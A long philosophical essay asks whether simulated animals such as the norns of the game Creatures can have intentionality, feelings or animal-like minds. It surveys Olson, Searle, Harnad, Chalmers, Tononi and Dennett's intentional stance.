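# Can a simulated animal have a mind? Intentionality, feeling and the criteria for attributing them

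## What is a simulated animal, and what is being asked about it?

A simulated animal is a software creature with senses, actions and goals inside a simulated environment, built to resemble an animal in behaviour, design or wiring. Examples range from the virtual pets of the 1990s to the fruit flies that researchers simulated in 2026 using maps of real nervous systems. Philosophers, biologists and programmers disagree about whether such a creature could have a mind. They dispute whether anything in it is really about food or danger, and whether it could be hungry in the way a dog is. The norn, from the 1996 computer game *Creatures*, is a useful example because its designers published how it works.

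### Inside a norn

Norns are small, furry, two-legged animals that live in a cartoon landscape about fifteen computer screens wide and four high, with food, toys and lifts. The player looks after them with a hand-shaped pointer that can carry objects, stroke a norn or slap it. Steve Grand created the game. Shortly before it went on sale, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) described its design in a technical report, *Creatures*.

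The norn's needs are represented by a simulated body chemistry. Each chemical consists only of an identifying number between 0 and 255 and a number for its concentration, and the norn's genes determine which chemicals react with each other. Some chemicals represent drives, such as the drive to reduce hunger or avoid pain, and a higher concentration means a more pressing drive. Alan Zucconi, in a later walk-through of the norn's brain, counts thirteen drives, including fear, loneliness and boredom.

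If a piece of food lies in the norn's line of sight, a neuron that stands for food becomes active, without any simulation of light falling on a retina. The norn's brain has roughly 1,000 simulated neurons in nine groups, or "lobes", and about 5,000 connections. Two of the lobes direct attention. Cells for the different classes of object compete, and the norn looks at the object whose cell wins and directs its next action at it.

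Signals from the senses and the drives also reach a lobe of 640 "concept" cells. Each has between one and four inputs and fires when all of them are firing, so a cell with inputs for hunger, food and nearness fires when the norn is hungry and food is in reach. The brain has around 128 sensory inputs, which can be combined in fours in more than ten million ways, far too many for each combination to have its own cell. Cells that prove useless therefore lose their connections and form new ones. The concept cells connect to sixteen decision cells, most of which stand for an action such as "push" or "walk west", and the most active decision cell determines what the norn does. Norns eat by pushing food, so a norn eats if its attention is on food and "push" is the most active cell.

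Learning rests on two chemical reactions:

- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

Events in the world release the raisers and reducers. The reward chemical strengthens the connections that encourage an action, and the punishment chemical strengthens those that discourage it. A connection can change only if it has recently carried a signal to the cell for the current action. This ability fades gradually, so a slightly delayed reward still reaches the right connections.

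A single meal shows how a norn learns, using invented numbers and simplified arithmetic. Time without food has raised the norn's hunger from 20 to 70. Food lies within reach, and the concept cell for "hungry, food, near" fires at 0.7. Its connection to "push" has a strength of 0.50 and contributes 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35, while its connection to "walk west" has a strength of 0.40 and contributes 0.28. "Push" receives more input, so the norn pushes the food and eats it. The food releases 50 units of hunger reducer, which use up 50 units of hunger and produce 50 units of reward, so hunger returns to 20. The reward raises the strength of the connection to "push" from 0.50 to 0.70. Most of that gain soon fades, because a connection's short-term strength drifts back towards a long-term value that changes more slowly. The long-term value has also risen slightly, so the connection settles at 0.54. The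 next time the norn is this hungry beside food, "push" receives 0.378 and "walk west" still receives 0.28.

A second helping straight afterwards would have only 20 units of hunger left to react with, so it would produce only 20 units of reward. A third would produce none, and any unpleasant side effect of the food would then make the overall effect a punishment. Norns learn in this way to eat when hungry and to stop when full.

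Norns learn to eat when hungry partly from their meals and partly from "instincts" supplied by their designers, which are genes that trigger reward or punishment under set conditions. Zucconi lists nineteen of these, including one that encourages eating when hungry. Grand and colleagues called the learning mechanism primitively behaviourist. They had seen norns apparently cooperate over a ball or chase one another out of unrequited love, but they could not say how much of this was genuine and how much was the observer's anthropomorphism.

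### Where the behaviour comes from

Other simulated animals get their behaviour by other routes, and some theories of mind make the route decisive.

- Written by hand: in the flocks that Craig Reynolds published in 1987, each simulated bird follows rules of Reynolds's own for staying near its neighbours, matching their speed and avoiding collisions.
- Driven by internal needs: the norn does different things in the same surroundings as its chemistry changes.
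- Evolved: Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994, which *Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes, have bodies of connected blocks, and a genetic algorithm selected them for tasks such as swimming, hopping or winning possession of a block.
- Trained: the virtual rat that researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind presented in 2024 has a neural network that learned, by trial and error, to move a simulated body as real rats had moved.
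- Run from a map of a real nervous system: the fruit flies of 2026 take their wiring from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them.

One creature can belong under several of these headings. The norn's designers wrote its first brain and about 320 genes by hand. Experience then changes the connections in a norn's brain, and breeding with mutation can alter the design over generations.

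Attempts to build artificial animals predate the software used to simulate them. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises", each with two electronic valves for a nervous system, which steered towards a light, backed away from obstacles and returned to a hutch to recharge. In a 1978 commentary, "Why not the whole iguana?", Daniel Dennett urged researchers to model one whole simple creature, even an imaginary one, instead of one part of human ability such as playing chess. Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) described imaginary carts whose light sensors connect directly to their motors. Crossing two wires turns a cart that steers away from a lamp into one that speeds towards it, and an onlooker who cannot see the wires will readily speak of fear and aggression. At about the same time, Stewart Wilson coined the word "animat" for an artificial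 animal. Wilson's animat searched a grid for food and learned which moves led to it.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether a norn is really hungry may be asking whether the state called "hunger" is about anything (such as food), whether the norn feels anything, or whether its mind, if it has one, is like an animal's.

The first question concerns intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to represent things or stand for them. A state's content is what it is about, or how it represents things as being. Intentionality in this sense is different from doing something on purpose. A fear of dogs is about dogs, even if nobody decided to have it. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, uses the example of a unicorn to show what is peculiar about the relation between a mental state and what it is about. Nobody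 can ride a unicorn, because there are none, but a person can want to.

States with content can also be wrong. A dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place has a false belief about where the bone is. Many philosophers treat this possibility of error as a mark of real representation. Ridges on a sandy sea floor match the direction of the waves above them, as Allen points out, but this gives no reason to credit the sea floor with intentionality. The norn is harder to classify. On Zucconi's account of the wiring, typing a noun adds to the activity of the same attention cells as seeing the object does, so the word "food" could make the food cell the most active with no food in view. Perhaps the norn then represents food that is not there, or perhaps one cell is simply more active than the others. The wiring diagram alone is not enough to choose between these descriptions.

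Pictures, signposts and words are about things too, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that their intentionality seems to derive from the minds that produce them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and they call the aboutness that a state has in its own right original intentionality. Much of the intentionality in a norn looks derived. Chemical number 66, for instance, is progesterone because the programmers decided that it would be. If the same is true of hunger, a norn's hunger is about food only in the way that the printed word "food" is. Unlike a printed word, though, the hunger chemical would keep steering norns towards food even if everybody forgot what its label meant. Much of the argument over the first question is about how much this difference matters.

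Affect covers states that are good or bad for the creature that has them, such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, above all experience that feels good or bad. A state might function as hunger in a creature that felt nothing, and whether norns feel their drives is a separate dispute. In *The emotional machine*, an interview in Salon, Grand was willing to call norns alive but described them as "certainly not conscious", reasoning that they react to their surroundings but cannot imagine anything or think ahead.

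The third question concerns animality, which on different views is a matter of biology, mental organisation or way of living. Psychologists have a fairly exact way to study mental organisation. They call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in what the action brings about and in what the outcome is worth. A rat may learn to press a lever for a certain food and later fall ill after eating that food somewhere else. If it then presses less, before the lever has delivered any more of the food, it is behaving as though it knew what the lever was for. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, discuss how learned links between actions and outcomes could produce this psychology of belief and desire. A norn's learned links run from situations to actions, and its brain does not represent the coming result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine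 so judged in 2000 that norns only seem to pursue goals and are really habit machines.

A yes to one of the three questions does not imply a yes to the next. Allen describes acacia trees that release ethylene when antelope browse on them; within five to ten minutes, trees up to fifty yards downwind raise the tannin in their leaves, to levels that can kill the antelope. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on how similar states helped ancestors survive, so the ethylene has intentionality and is about browsing animals. Few people would conclude that an acacia feels alarm. Millikan also accepts the reverse case, in which an exact duplicate of a person, formed by pure accident, might be conscious but would have no beliefs or desires because it has no history. Both verdicts depend on her theory. John Searle, who ties intentionality to awareness, would deny that the ethylene has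 intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* treats it as an open question whether consciousness or intentionality depends on the other.

Whether a program has feelings is a separate question from whether its mind resembles an animal's. If a program's only feeling were a dull discomfort whenever some number in its memory passed 100, and it had no body to feed, no rivals and nothing to learn, it would be sentient, but its mind would be unlike any animal's. Conversely, a simulated fly might share much of a real fly's mental organisation while it remained an open question whether it felt anything.

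Functionalism bears on all three questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that what makes something a mental state of a given type is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever the system's internal constitution. On this view, hunger might be the state that lack of food produces and that makes a creature seek food and eat, so a program could have it just as a body could. It does not follow that norns are hungry, because a functionalist still has to say how much of the role is essential. Hunger in a dog affects memory, sleep, temper and dealings with other dogs, whereas the single number that represents hunger in a norn has much more limited effects.

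### Five families of criteria

People use five kinds of criteria to answer these questions. Behavioural criteria concern what the creature does. Functional criteria concern what its internal states do. Historical criteria concern what selection, learning or training shaped those states to do. Biological criteria require life, or some feature of living bodies such as metabolism. Relational criteria concern the creature's place in a shared life with others, including the attachment that players form to their norns.

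Each family of criteria has stricter and looser versions. Donald Davidson's is one of the strictest behavioural criteria. As Allen summarises it, having a belief requires the concept of belief, which requires the ability to interpret speech. Dogs fail this test, and learning to respond to "push toy" would hardly be enough for a norn to pass it. Biological criteria vary as widely. Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, distinguishes three senses of metabolism. The weakest would allow creatures that exist only in computer electronics to count as alive, but the next excludes them. In a 2000 remark reproduced on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, Grand called norns alive because they reproduce themselves and metabolise, evidently using "metabolise" in a permissive sense.

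The families of criteria can also give different results for the same pair of creatures. Suppose one norn inherited its genome through fifty generations of breeding and survival in the game. A player then enters an identical genome, gene by gene, with the publisher's editing software and hatches a second norn that happens to have the same connections and chemistry. Behavioural and functional criteria must give the same result for both norns. Under a historical criterion such as Millikan's, the first norn's states could be about food while the second's are, so far, about nothing.

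## Is there something in the computer that could have a mind?

Anyone who applies one of the five families of criteria assumes that there is a creature to apply it to. With a dog, it is obvious what that creature is. A player who says "that norn is hungry" points at a patch of coloured light on a screen. But the norn's hunger keeps rising after it wanders out of view, so the hungry thing, if there is one, must be something other than the light.

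### Four candidates

This puzzle first came up in arguments about life. Christopher Langton, who coined the phrase "artificial life" and organised the field's first conference, hoped for computer models so lifelike that they would be examples of life rather than models of it. He also argued that any definition of life broad enough to cover all known organisms would cover some computer processes too. This position is called strong artificial life. Thompson (2012) describes its defenders as holding that the properties necessary and sufficient for life are purely formal, so a computer could realise life as well as simulate it. The parallel view about minds is that running the right program is enough for having one.

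In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) asked which thing the programmers were calling alive and, if it is material, what matter it consists of. Olson also asked where it is if it is not inside the computer, and what would then prevent it from physically harming the user. Bedau (1992), in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, had already listed the machine, the processes inside it and the program as things that might be alive. Olson added the inhabitant of a virtual world and raised problems for all four.

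The answer Olson heard most often was that a computer organism is an abstract pattern of information, something like a program. A program in this sense is what a company copyrights, not any copy of it on a disk. It has no shape or location, and it cannot change, since corrupting a copy leaves the program itself as it was. Organisms, by contrast, grow, metabolise and die. Olson compares calling a program alive to calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive, as opposed to the individual elephants.

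This step also applies to minds. The norn's hunger rose from 20 to 70 between meals, but an abstract pattern is no hungrier at noon than at eleven. A defender could reply that the pattern includes the whole history, with hunger at 20 at one point and 70 at another. But including both values does not make the pattern change, just as a musical score does not get louder because it includes a crescendo.

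Olson had a second argument against the idea that patterns of information are alive. A real elephant also embodies lifelike patterns, so if patterns can be alive, there are purely informational elephants in addition to the five-ton animals that eat 300 pounds of plants a day. By analogy, each informational organism in a computer should have a physical organism to go with it, and we would again have to look for that organism in the hardware.

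Olson objects to the alternative view that the organism is an electronic process in the circuits. An elephant's metabolism is also a process, and it is lifelike enough to meet the same standard, so it must be an organism if any electronic process is. But the elephant is not its metabolism, which does not weigh five tons, so there would be two living things where we thought there was one. Nor would treating the process as the organism remove the need for living hardware. A metabolism needs an elephant to go on in, and a living process in a computer should likewise need a living piece of hardware.

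The double count would seem even worse for minds if the process were itself hungry, since every hungry elephant would then contain a second subject of hunger. But people who describe the mind as a process can mean that being hungry is something an animal does, as a waltz is something dancers do. That avoids the second subject, although it leaves open who or what is being hungry in the case of the norn.

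The third candidate is a physical object, which Olson thought the most defensible, though strange. The organism would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon inside the computer's casing, with a definite size and mass. It could move only by taking in more circuitry or giving some up, so it would be more like a vegetable than an animal. When the program stopped, it would die and leave a corpse. Olson argued that the atoms in a bacterium, which are not individually alive, make up a living thing because a special kind of chemical activity unites them, and that electronic activity of similar complexity could perhaps unite atoms of metal and silicon. If so, biologists would have to recognise a division between chemical and electronic life more basic than the one between bacteria and organisms whose cells have nuclei.

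Circuits exist, change and cause things, which makes them good candidates for having mental states. Their boundaries are more of a problem. A bacterium's metabolism roughly determines which atoms belong to it, but ten norns in one game share a processor, which runs their brains in turn. If a player saves the game and loads it on another computer, then on the hardware reading one creature has ended and another has begun, even though the second has all the habits the first one learned. These consequences are awkward but not absurd, and a mind may need less unity than an organism does. It might be enough for the whole computer to be hungry, perhaps with ten separate hungers at once.

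The last candidate is a concrete organism in a world of its own, with its own laws of nature and no spatial relation to ours. Some researchers thought of computer organisms this way. Steen Rasmussen wrote that an artificial organism must perceive a second reality that is as real to it as ours is to us. Olson compared this with believing that Tolkien brought a planet of elves and goblins into existence by writing *The Hobbit*. Novelists would then have supernatural powers and be responsible for their characters' suffering.

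Olson considered the reply that a program is far more specific than a novel. Conan Doyle left no way to work out what Sherlock Holmes would do in a situation outside the stories, whereas a program ideally yields a definite result from any starting conditions. Olson answered that adding detail to a description makes it less likely to be true of anything. That is correct about descriptions, but running a program also causes events in a machine. These events cause one another in an order that matches the events in the virtual world, unlike the sentences of a novel, which do not act on each other.

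### Digital objects

Defenders of computer organisms can build on that difference. Brian Keeley, whom Olson quotes, discussed "blip world", an imitation of Thomas Ray's program Tierra. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, and some evolve into parasites that exploit other programs' code. Keeley held that blip world's lifelike behaviour comes from its physical properties, not its computational ones, because the computer is an ordinary physical machine. Robert Davidge similarly claimed that transistors make up computer organisms much as molecules make up natural ones. In effect, both chose Olson's third candidate.

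Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, defends virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects and not fictional ones. Beisbart explains that, on this view, a virtual cat is roughly a data structure, and computations in the hardware make it up. A data structure is an organised collection of bits, each of which is typically a circuit element at a high or low voltage. For a norn, the data structure would be the stored record of its drives, connection strengths, position and everything else the program keeps about it.

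A data structure considered as an abstract type faces Olson's first objection, but the structure stored in this machine today can change and have effects. When the number for hunger rises, the norn on the screen starts looking for food. The stored structure is like an ocean wave, which has its own height and speed and crosses a bay while the water mostly stays where it is. A norn's record can likewise move from one chip to another, or to another computer, which makes the saved game less puzzling.

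Olson would probably class such a thing as a process and object that there must also be a living object underneath. But the elephant argument is weaker here. It worked because there was already a living animal with clear boundaries, so counting its metabolism as an organism would have added a second one. In a computer that runs ten norns, no piece of silicon is as good a candidate for the third norn. The data structure may be the only candidate, in which case counting it as the norn would not add a second organism.

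Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* (2019) that if virtual digitalism is right about games, it should also apply to the objects in scientific simulations. A simulated hurricane in a forecaster's computer would then be a real digital object with real effects, such as a warning on the evening news, but it would not be windy. Similarly, a norn could be a real digital object without being hungry.

### Storms, furnaces and sums

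Rasmussen had an argument that seemed to go straight from simulation to life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, sets out its premises:

- a universal computer can simulate any physical process;
- life is a physical process;
- there are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones.

Rasmussen inferred that life in a computer is possible. Replacing "life" with "hurricane" leaves the premises just as plausible, but the conclusion becomes that a computer could contain a hurricane. The premises support only the claim that a computer could simulate life. To conclude that a computer could contain life, Rasmussen also needs the premise that a good enough simulation of life is life.

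John Searle made the corresponding point about minds in 1980. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and Searle saw no better reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Searle imagined following a program for answering questions in Chinese. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, discusses a version in which Searle memorises all the rules for handling the symbols and corresponds flawlessly with a Chinese pen pal, yet does not understand a word. The theory under attack holds that anything running the program understands Chinese. Searle runs it and does not understand Chinese, so the theory is false.

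Critics have replied that memorising the program might produce a second mind in Searle's head, one that knows Chinese and that Searle is not aware of. Harnad thought this was about as likely as clairvoyance. The dispute depends on which thing is supposed to have the property, which is the question Olson asked about organisms.

Harnad extended the argument from minds to life, arguing that virtual creatures are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". A simulation of the solar system contains no mass, motion or gravity, however accurately it predicts the positions of the planets. Harnad called such simulations "symbolic oracles", meaning that people can consult them about real things.

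Harnad held that nothing in a computer simulation is alive, and Langton tried to change his mind with a thought experiment. Langton asked him to imagine a computer simulating the early Earth so well that life evolved in the simulation, then mammals, and eventually a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad having the same conversation. Harnad granted that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the computer, but he still held his position. A real planet has its mass whatever anybody thinks, whereas a number in a simulation represents mass only if someone interprets it that way. Harnad thought people treat simulated thinking as real because nobody can observe thinking, but nobody can observe gravity either, and people don't treat simulated gravity as real.

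The objection applies only to systems that do nothing but manipulate discrete symbols. It therefore counts against a norn but not against W. Grey Walter's tortoises, whose light sensors responded to actual light. Harnad allowed that people might build living things from radically different materials, and he was ready to extend human rights to a robot that could do everything people do.

*Learning from functionalism* (2010), a chapter that Elliott Sober first published in 1992, uses the older debate about minds to examine strong artificial life. Functionalists had argued that a mind need not consist of neurons, and Bedau's 1992 paper shows why the same idea is attractive for life, since organisms elsewhere could have a chemistry that is not based on carbon. Sober first separated out a use of computers that nobody disputes. An engineer can use a computer to calculate how a bridge will behave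 under stress without the computer being a bridge. Biologists had used computers in this way since the 1960s to help them think about their models.

Something that could be made of many different materials may still need to have particular physical effects. Human eyes and horseshoe-crab eyes, for example, work differently, and Harnad expected that there were many more ways to build an eye, but every eye has to turn light into some other signal. A program that receives a list of numbers describing a scene has not done that. A functionalist about eyes can therefore hold that an eye could be made of almost anything and still deny that a norn has eyes.

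*Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*, a 1996 reply to Sober, raises the question of what the concept of life adds to biology beyond the "signs of life", such as reproduction. If it adds nothing, the dispute over whether norns are alive may only be about how to use a word. Harnad would agree about life, since a complete physical description of an organism leaves nothing more to learn about whether it is alive. He thinks minds are different because people given such a description could still wonder whether the creature felt anything. Broadening the definition of life could therefore make norns count as alive without making them feel anything.

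In many cases, simulating something is also a way of doing it. A program that simulates an abacus adding 7 and 5 does add them, and gets 12. If a simulated rat finds that left, left, right leads to the food in a simulated maze, anyone who builds the same maze out of wood can follow that route to the food, so it makes little sense to call it a mere simulation of a route. Bedau's examples are a program that improvises jazz, which seems to produce real jazz, and a theorem-prover, whose proofs are as genuine as a mathematician's.

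Self-organisation may belong with these. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is "alive" or "dead". A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live one survives if two or three are. Stable shapes form, and some travel across the grid. Bedau's overview, also titled *Artificial Life*, calls this a new instance of self-organisation, not a representation of the chemical kind. The order is there whether or not anyone interprets the squares, so Harnad cannot be right that everything in a simulation beyond the bare symbols depends on interpretation.

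Sums differ from storms in that they depend only on organisation. Anything whose parts affect one another in the right pattern can add, whether it is made of beads or transistors. Heat depends on the motion of molecules, so a system can copy the pattern of a furnace's workings and stay cold. Hunger might depend on organisation alone, or it might also require certain material effects. In a dog it seems to involve both. Hunger directs the dog's attention and drives it to search, and it also helps keep the dog's body supplied with energy. A norn's hunger plays a limited version of the first role but not the second, because virtual food contains no calories.

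Kary and Mahner (2002), in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, make a related distinction between activities and tasks. A thing's activity is whatever it does, such as a heart's rhythmic contraction. Quite different devices can take over one of its tasks, such as pumping blood. They define digesting as breaking a substance down chemically and storing the energy in the bonds of other molecules. A brewery meets this definition, but a computer running a perfect model of the stomach does not. They add that if modelling a thing's behaviour amounted to being that thing, Kepler would be a solar system. They also reject the claim by Grand, the norn's creator, that people eat patterns and not things, on the grounds that nobody could live on simulated food.

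Kary and Mahner classify thinking as an activity of brains and conclude that a computer model of a thinking thing does not think. Their definition of digestion mentions chemistry, so it follows that a computer model of digestion does not digest. They have no comparable definition of thinking. Instead, they point out that particular mental abilities and disorders depend on particular events in neurons, such as the growth of new branches during learning. A functionalist will reply that this is how brains happen to learn. The analogy with digestion cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether thinking resembles digestion or addition.

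### Organisation or circuitry

Chalmers gives the most developed case for putting minds with the sums. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* relies on the idea of an organisational invariant, a property shared by all systems with the same causal organisation. The causal organisation of a system is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, described without reference to what the parts consist of. Chalmers agrees that flying and digestion are not invariants of this kind. The argument has two premises:

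- computations can specify patterns of causal organisation, so a machine that runs the right computation has the corresponding organisation;
- having a mind is an organisational invariant.

It follows that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. The right computation is one that matches a real animal's organisation in fine detail. A norn's thousand or so neurons do not match any real animal's organisation this closely, so the argument gives no reason to think that norns are hungry. At most, it removes one reason to think that they could not be.

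The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Chalmers defends with a thought experiment called "dancing qualia". Suppose surgeons give a person a silicon duplicate of part of the brain, with the same organisation, and a switch that puts either the neurons or the silicon in control. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience of a tomato, say, from red to blue and back. The person could not notice or remark on the change, because noticing and remarking depend only on the organisation, which stays the same. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that experience could change so drastically without the person noticing, so he concludes that the neurons and the silicon would produce the same experiences.

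In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) rejects this argument as invalid. If thinking is like heating, a computer can simulate its causal structure but cannot implement it, just as a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house. The thought experiment is limited as a guide to simulated animals because its silicon part sits in a living head, where it receives and sends real signals. Someone persuaded that this part would preserve experience could still doubt that there would be any experience if the head, the body and the tomato were all simulated.

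Integrated information theory leads to a different objection. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed it in 2004, agrees with Chalmers that causal structure is what matters, but looks for it in the physical machine. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain its past and future states in ways they would not if the system were divided.

A program can simulate three neurons, where A excites B, B excites C and C inhibits A, by storing a number for each and updating the numbers by the same rules. Chalmers can point out that B's number depends on A's, since a different number for A would have led to a different number for B. A defender of integrated information theory replies that the stored numbers do not act on each other. A processor reads A's number, looks up a rule and writes B's number, and it would perform much the same operations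 for a spreadsheet. Tononi and Christof Koch have therefore argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness.

On Tononi's theory, two machines could run the same simulated animal, with identical behaviour at every step, and only one of them might be conscious, because of how its chips are wired. Chalmers's thought experiment is supposed to make such a difference hard to believe. Tononi's followers accept it, and they can add that a chip whose physical connections are laid out like a brain's might meet the theory's conditions for consciousness even if an ordinary chip does not. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* likewise treats artificial consciousness as more plausible the more brain-like or life-like the system becomes. The objection concerns only feeling, however, and whether a simulated animal's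 states could be about food depends on the theory of content one accepts.

Olson's third candidate lacked a way to decide which bits of circuitry belong together, and integrated information theory in effect supplies one. This counts against norns having minds of their own, because the theory's boundaries would follow the wiring of the chips, regardless of where one norn's data ends and the next one's begins.

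### Puppets and characters

Functionalists who set this objection aside face the opposite difficulty of attributing minds to too many things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss this difficulty in *AI Wellbeing*, where they argue that some agents built on language models have beliefs and desires. They describe a novelist who gives each character a full set of beliefs and desires, then works out step by step what the characters would do and how their world would respond. The novel records the results. A word processor has an internal setting whose role is to set the type size, so states of simulated things can evidently have functional roles. The novelist's method is also a kind of simulation, so her characters seem to have states with the roles of belief and desire. On many theories, that would make them believers.

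Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose to exclude them with a condition drawn from puppetry. However complex a marionette's behaviour was, people would still not credit it with a mind. They suggest this is because everything the marionette does is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about its doing it. To have beliefs and desires of its own, a system must behave in ways that can be explained without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. The novelist's characters fail this condition because each of their actions depends on her beliefs about it. In their view, Microsoft fails too, because if it sues Google, some lawyer has filed the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

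This gives Olson the principled difference between programs and novels that he asked for, at least where minds are concerned. It also distinguishes some simulated animals from others. Suppose a game designer wants players to see a deer drinking at sunset, and so scripts it to walk to the river at six every evening and lower its head. The deer drinks because the designer intended it to drink then and there, so it is a puppet, even though the designer isn't controlling it while the game runs. An animal that a player steers with a joystick fails this test even more clearly.

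A norn mostly meets the condition. Its designers gave it an instinct for eating when hungry, so they certainly thought about norns eating, but not about this norn pushing this piece of food at noon. It did so because its hunger level was 70, food was within reach and earlier meals had strengthened a connection. The instinct is the part of the norn that depends most on its designers' intentions, but even there they intended a general tendency and not a particular meal. Many designs fall between the scripted deer and the norn, such as a deer with the single rule "if thirst exceeds 50, walk to the nearest water". The condition therefore seems to come in degrees, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss.

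Passing this test does not show that a creature has a mind, since a thermostat also passes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even earthworms have beliefs and desires, because there are probably simpler explanations of their behavior.

The condition also fails to exclude some cases that a sceptic would want excluded. Suppose a clerk runs the norn's brain on paper, without knowing what the numbers are for. The clerk multiplies 0.7 by 0.54, gets 0.378, sees that this is larger than 0.28 and writes down the code that goes with the larger number. Every step goes through the clerk's mind, as every step of the Chinese program went through Searle's, but the clerk thinks only about arithmetic, never about a norn eating. Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition, this norn is no more a puppet than the one in the computer. Anyone who finds it incredible that a clerk and a stack of paper could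 be hungry needs a further objection, such as Tononi's requirement about physical wiring or Searle's claim that no program is enough.

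## Is it enough to behave as if it had beliefs and goals?

A norn does the same things in the same order whether a computer works out its next action or a clerk does so on paper. Anyone who judges minds purely by behaviour must therefore draw the same conclusion about both norns. Daniel Dennett developed the best-known view of this kind, that a creature has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them.

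### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the method as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

By default, the predictor assumes that the creature believes every truth that matters to its interests and that it could have learned from experience, and that it wants basic things such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation, for instance that the dog is digging in the wrong place because it did not see its owner move the bone.

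Dennett calls this the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is most useful when both alternatives would take too long. It helps people design traps for mammals, and Dennett thinks it works even on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are convinced the danger has passed.

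Dennett claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way over a wide range of behaviour. This seems to make everything a believer. Someone could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit, so treating it as an agent gave us no new predictions.

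Robert Nozick raised the opposite worry, that sufficiently clever observers would not need the stance. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would predict the broker's next phone call without mentioning beliefs. Beliefs might then exist only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that Martians who saw only particles would miss something real, namely what the different ways of placing the same order have in common. The broker could have ordered 500 shares in General Motors with countless other finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been much the same.

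### Which patterns are real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example uses frames of 900 dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with random errors in some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each choice between black and white. Suppose that the rule "ten black, ten white" takes 50 bits to state and that each exception takes 10 bits, enough to identify one dot among 900. Describing a frame with 20 exceptions then takes only 250 bits. With 85 exceptions, the description is as long as the full listing, although a more efficient code would allow more exceptions.

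Dennett's main example is a simulation. In Conway's Game of Life, one could in principle arrange about ten trillion squares into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule to every square through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move and expecting the computer to play it. The second method takes far less computation but is less certain, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. For Dennett, beliefs are real if talking about them makes prediction easier in this way.

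Attributing beliefs to a thermostat makes its behaviour almost no simpler to describe or predict. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but "it turns the boiler on below 19 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much. He also points out that the same device, attached to different parts, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. There is more reason to say so as engineers give it more ways to detect cold and respond to it, such as buying fuel and checking for draughts, because the device then suits fewer other jobs. Dennett thinks real representation does not suddenly begin at any point in this series of additions.

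Braitenberg's lamp-chasing cart has two sensors, each of which drives the motor on the opposite side. Someone who thinks the cart hates the lamp will correctly expect it to charge. But if the right-hand sensor is taped over, only the right-hand motor runs, and the cart veers off to the left. An angry animal with one eye covered could still find the lamp. A description of the wiring predicts both results, and it takes hardly more words than a description of the hatred.

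The norn is complicated enough for the intentional stance to be useful. Suppose an observer records 100 of its actions, each one of sixteen possibilities. Listing them takes 4 bits each, or 400 bits in total. A second observer knows what the norn could see and when it last ate, treats it as a rational agent, and predicts 80 of the actions correctly. Correcting each mistake takes 11 bits, 7 to identify the action and 4 to specify what the norn did instead. If the norn's beliefs and desires take 100 bits to state, the second description takes 100 + 20 × 11 = 320 bits. This is shorter than the full list, so the pattern is real by Dennett's standard.

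A third observer leaves out the beliefs and assumes that the norn does whatever has best relieved its strongest drive in similar situations. If this rule takes 120 bits to state and predicts 90 actions correctly, the total is 120 + 10 × 11 = 230 bits. These figures are invented, but the ranking is likely because this rule roughly describes how the norn's brain works.

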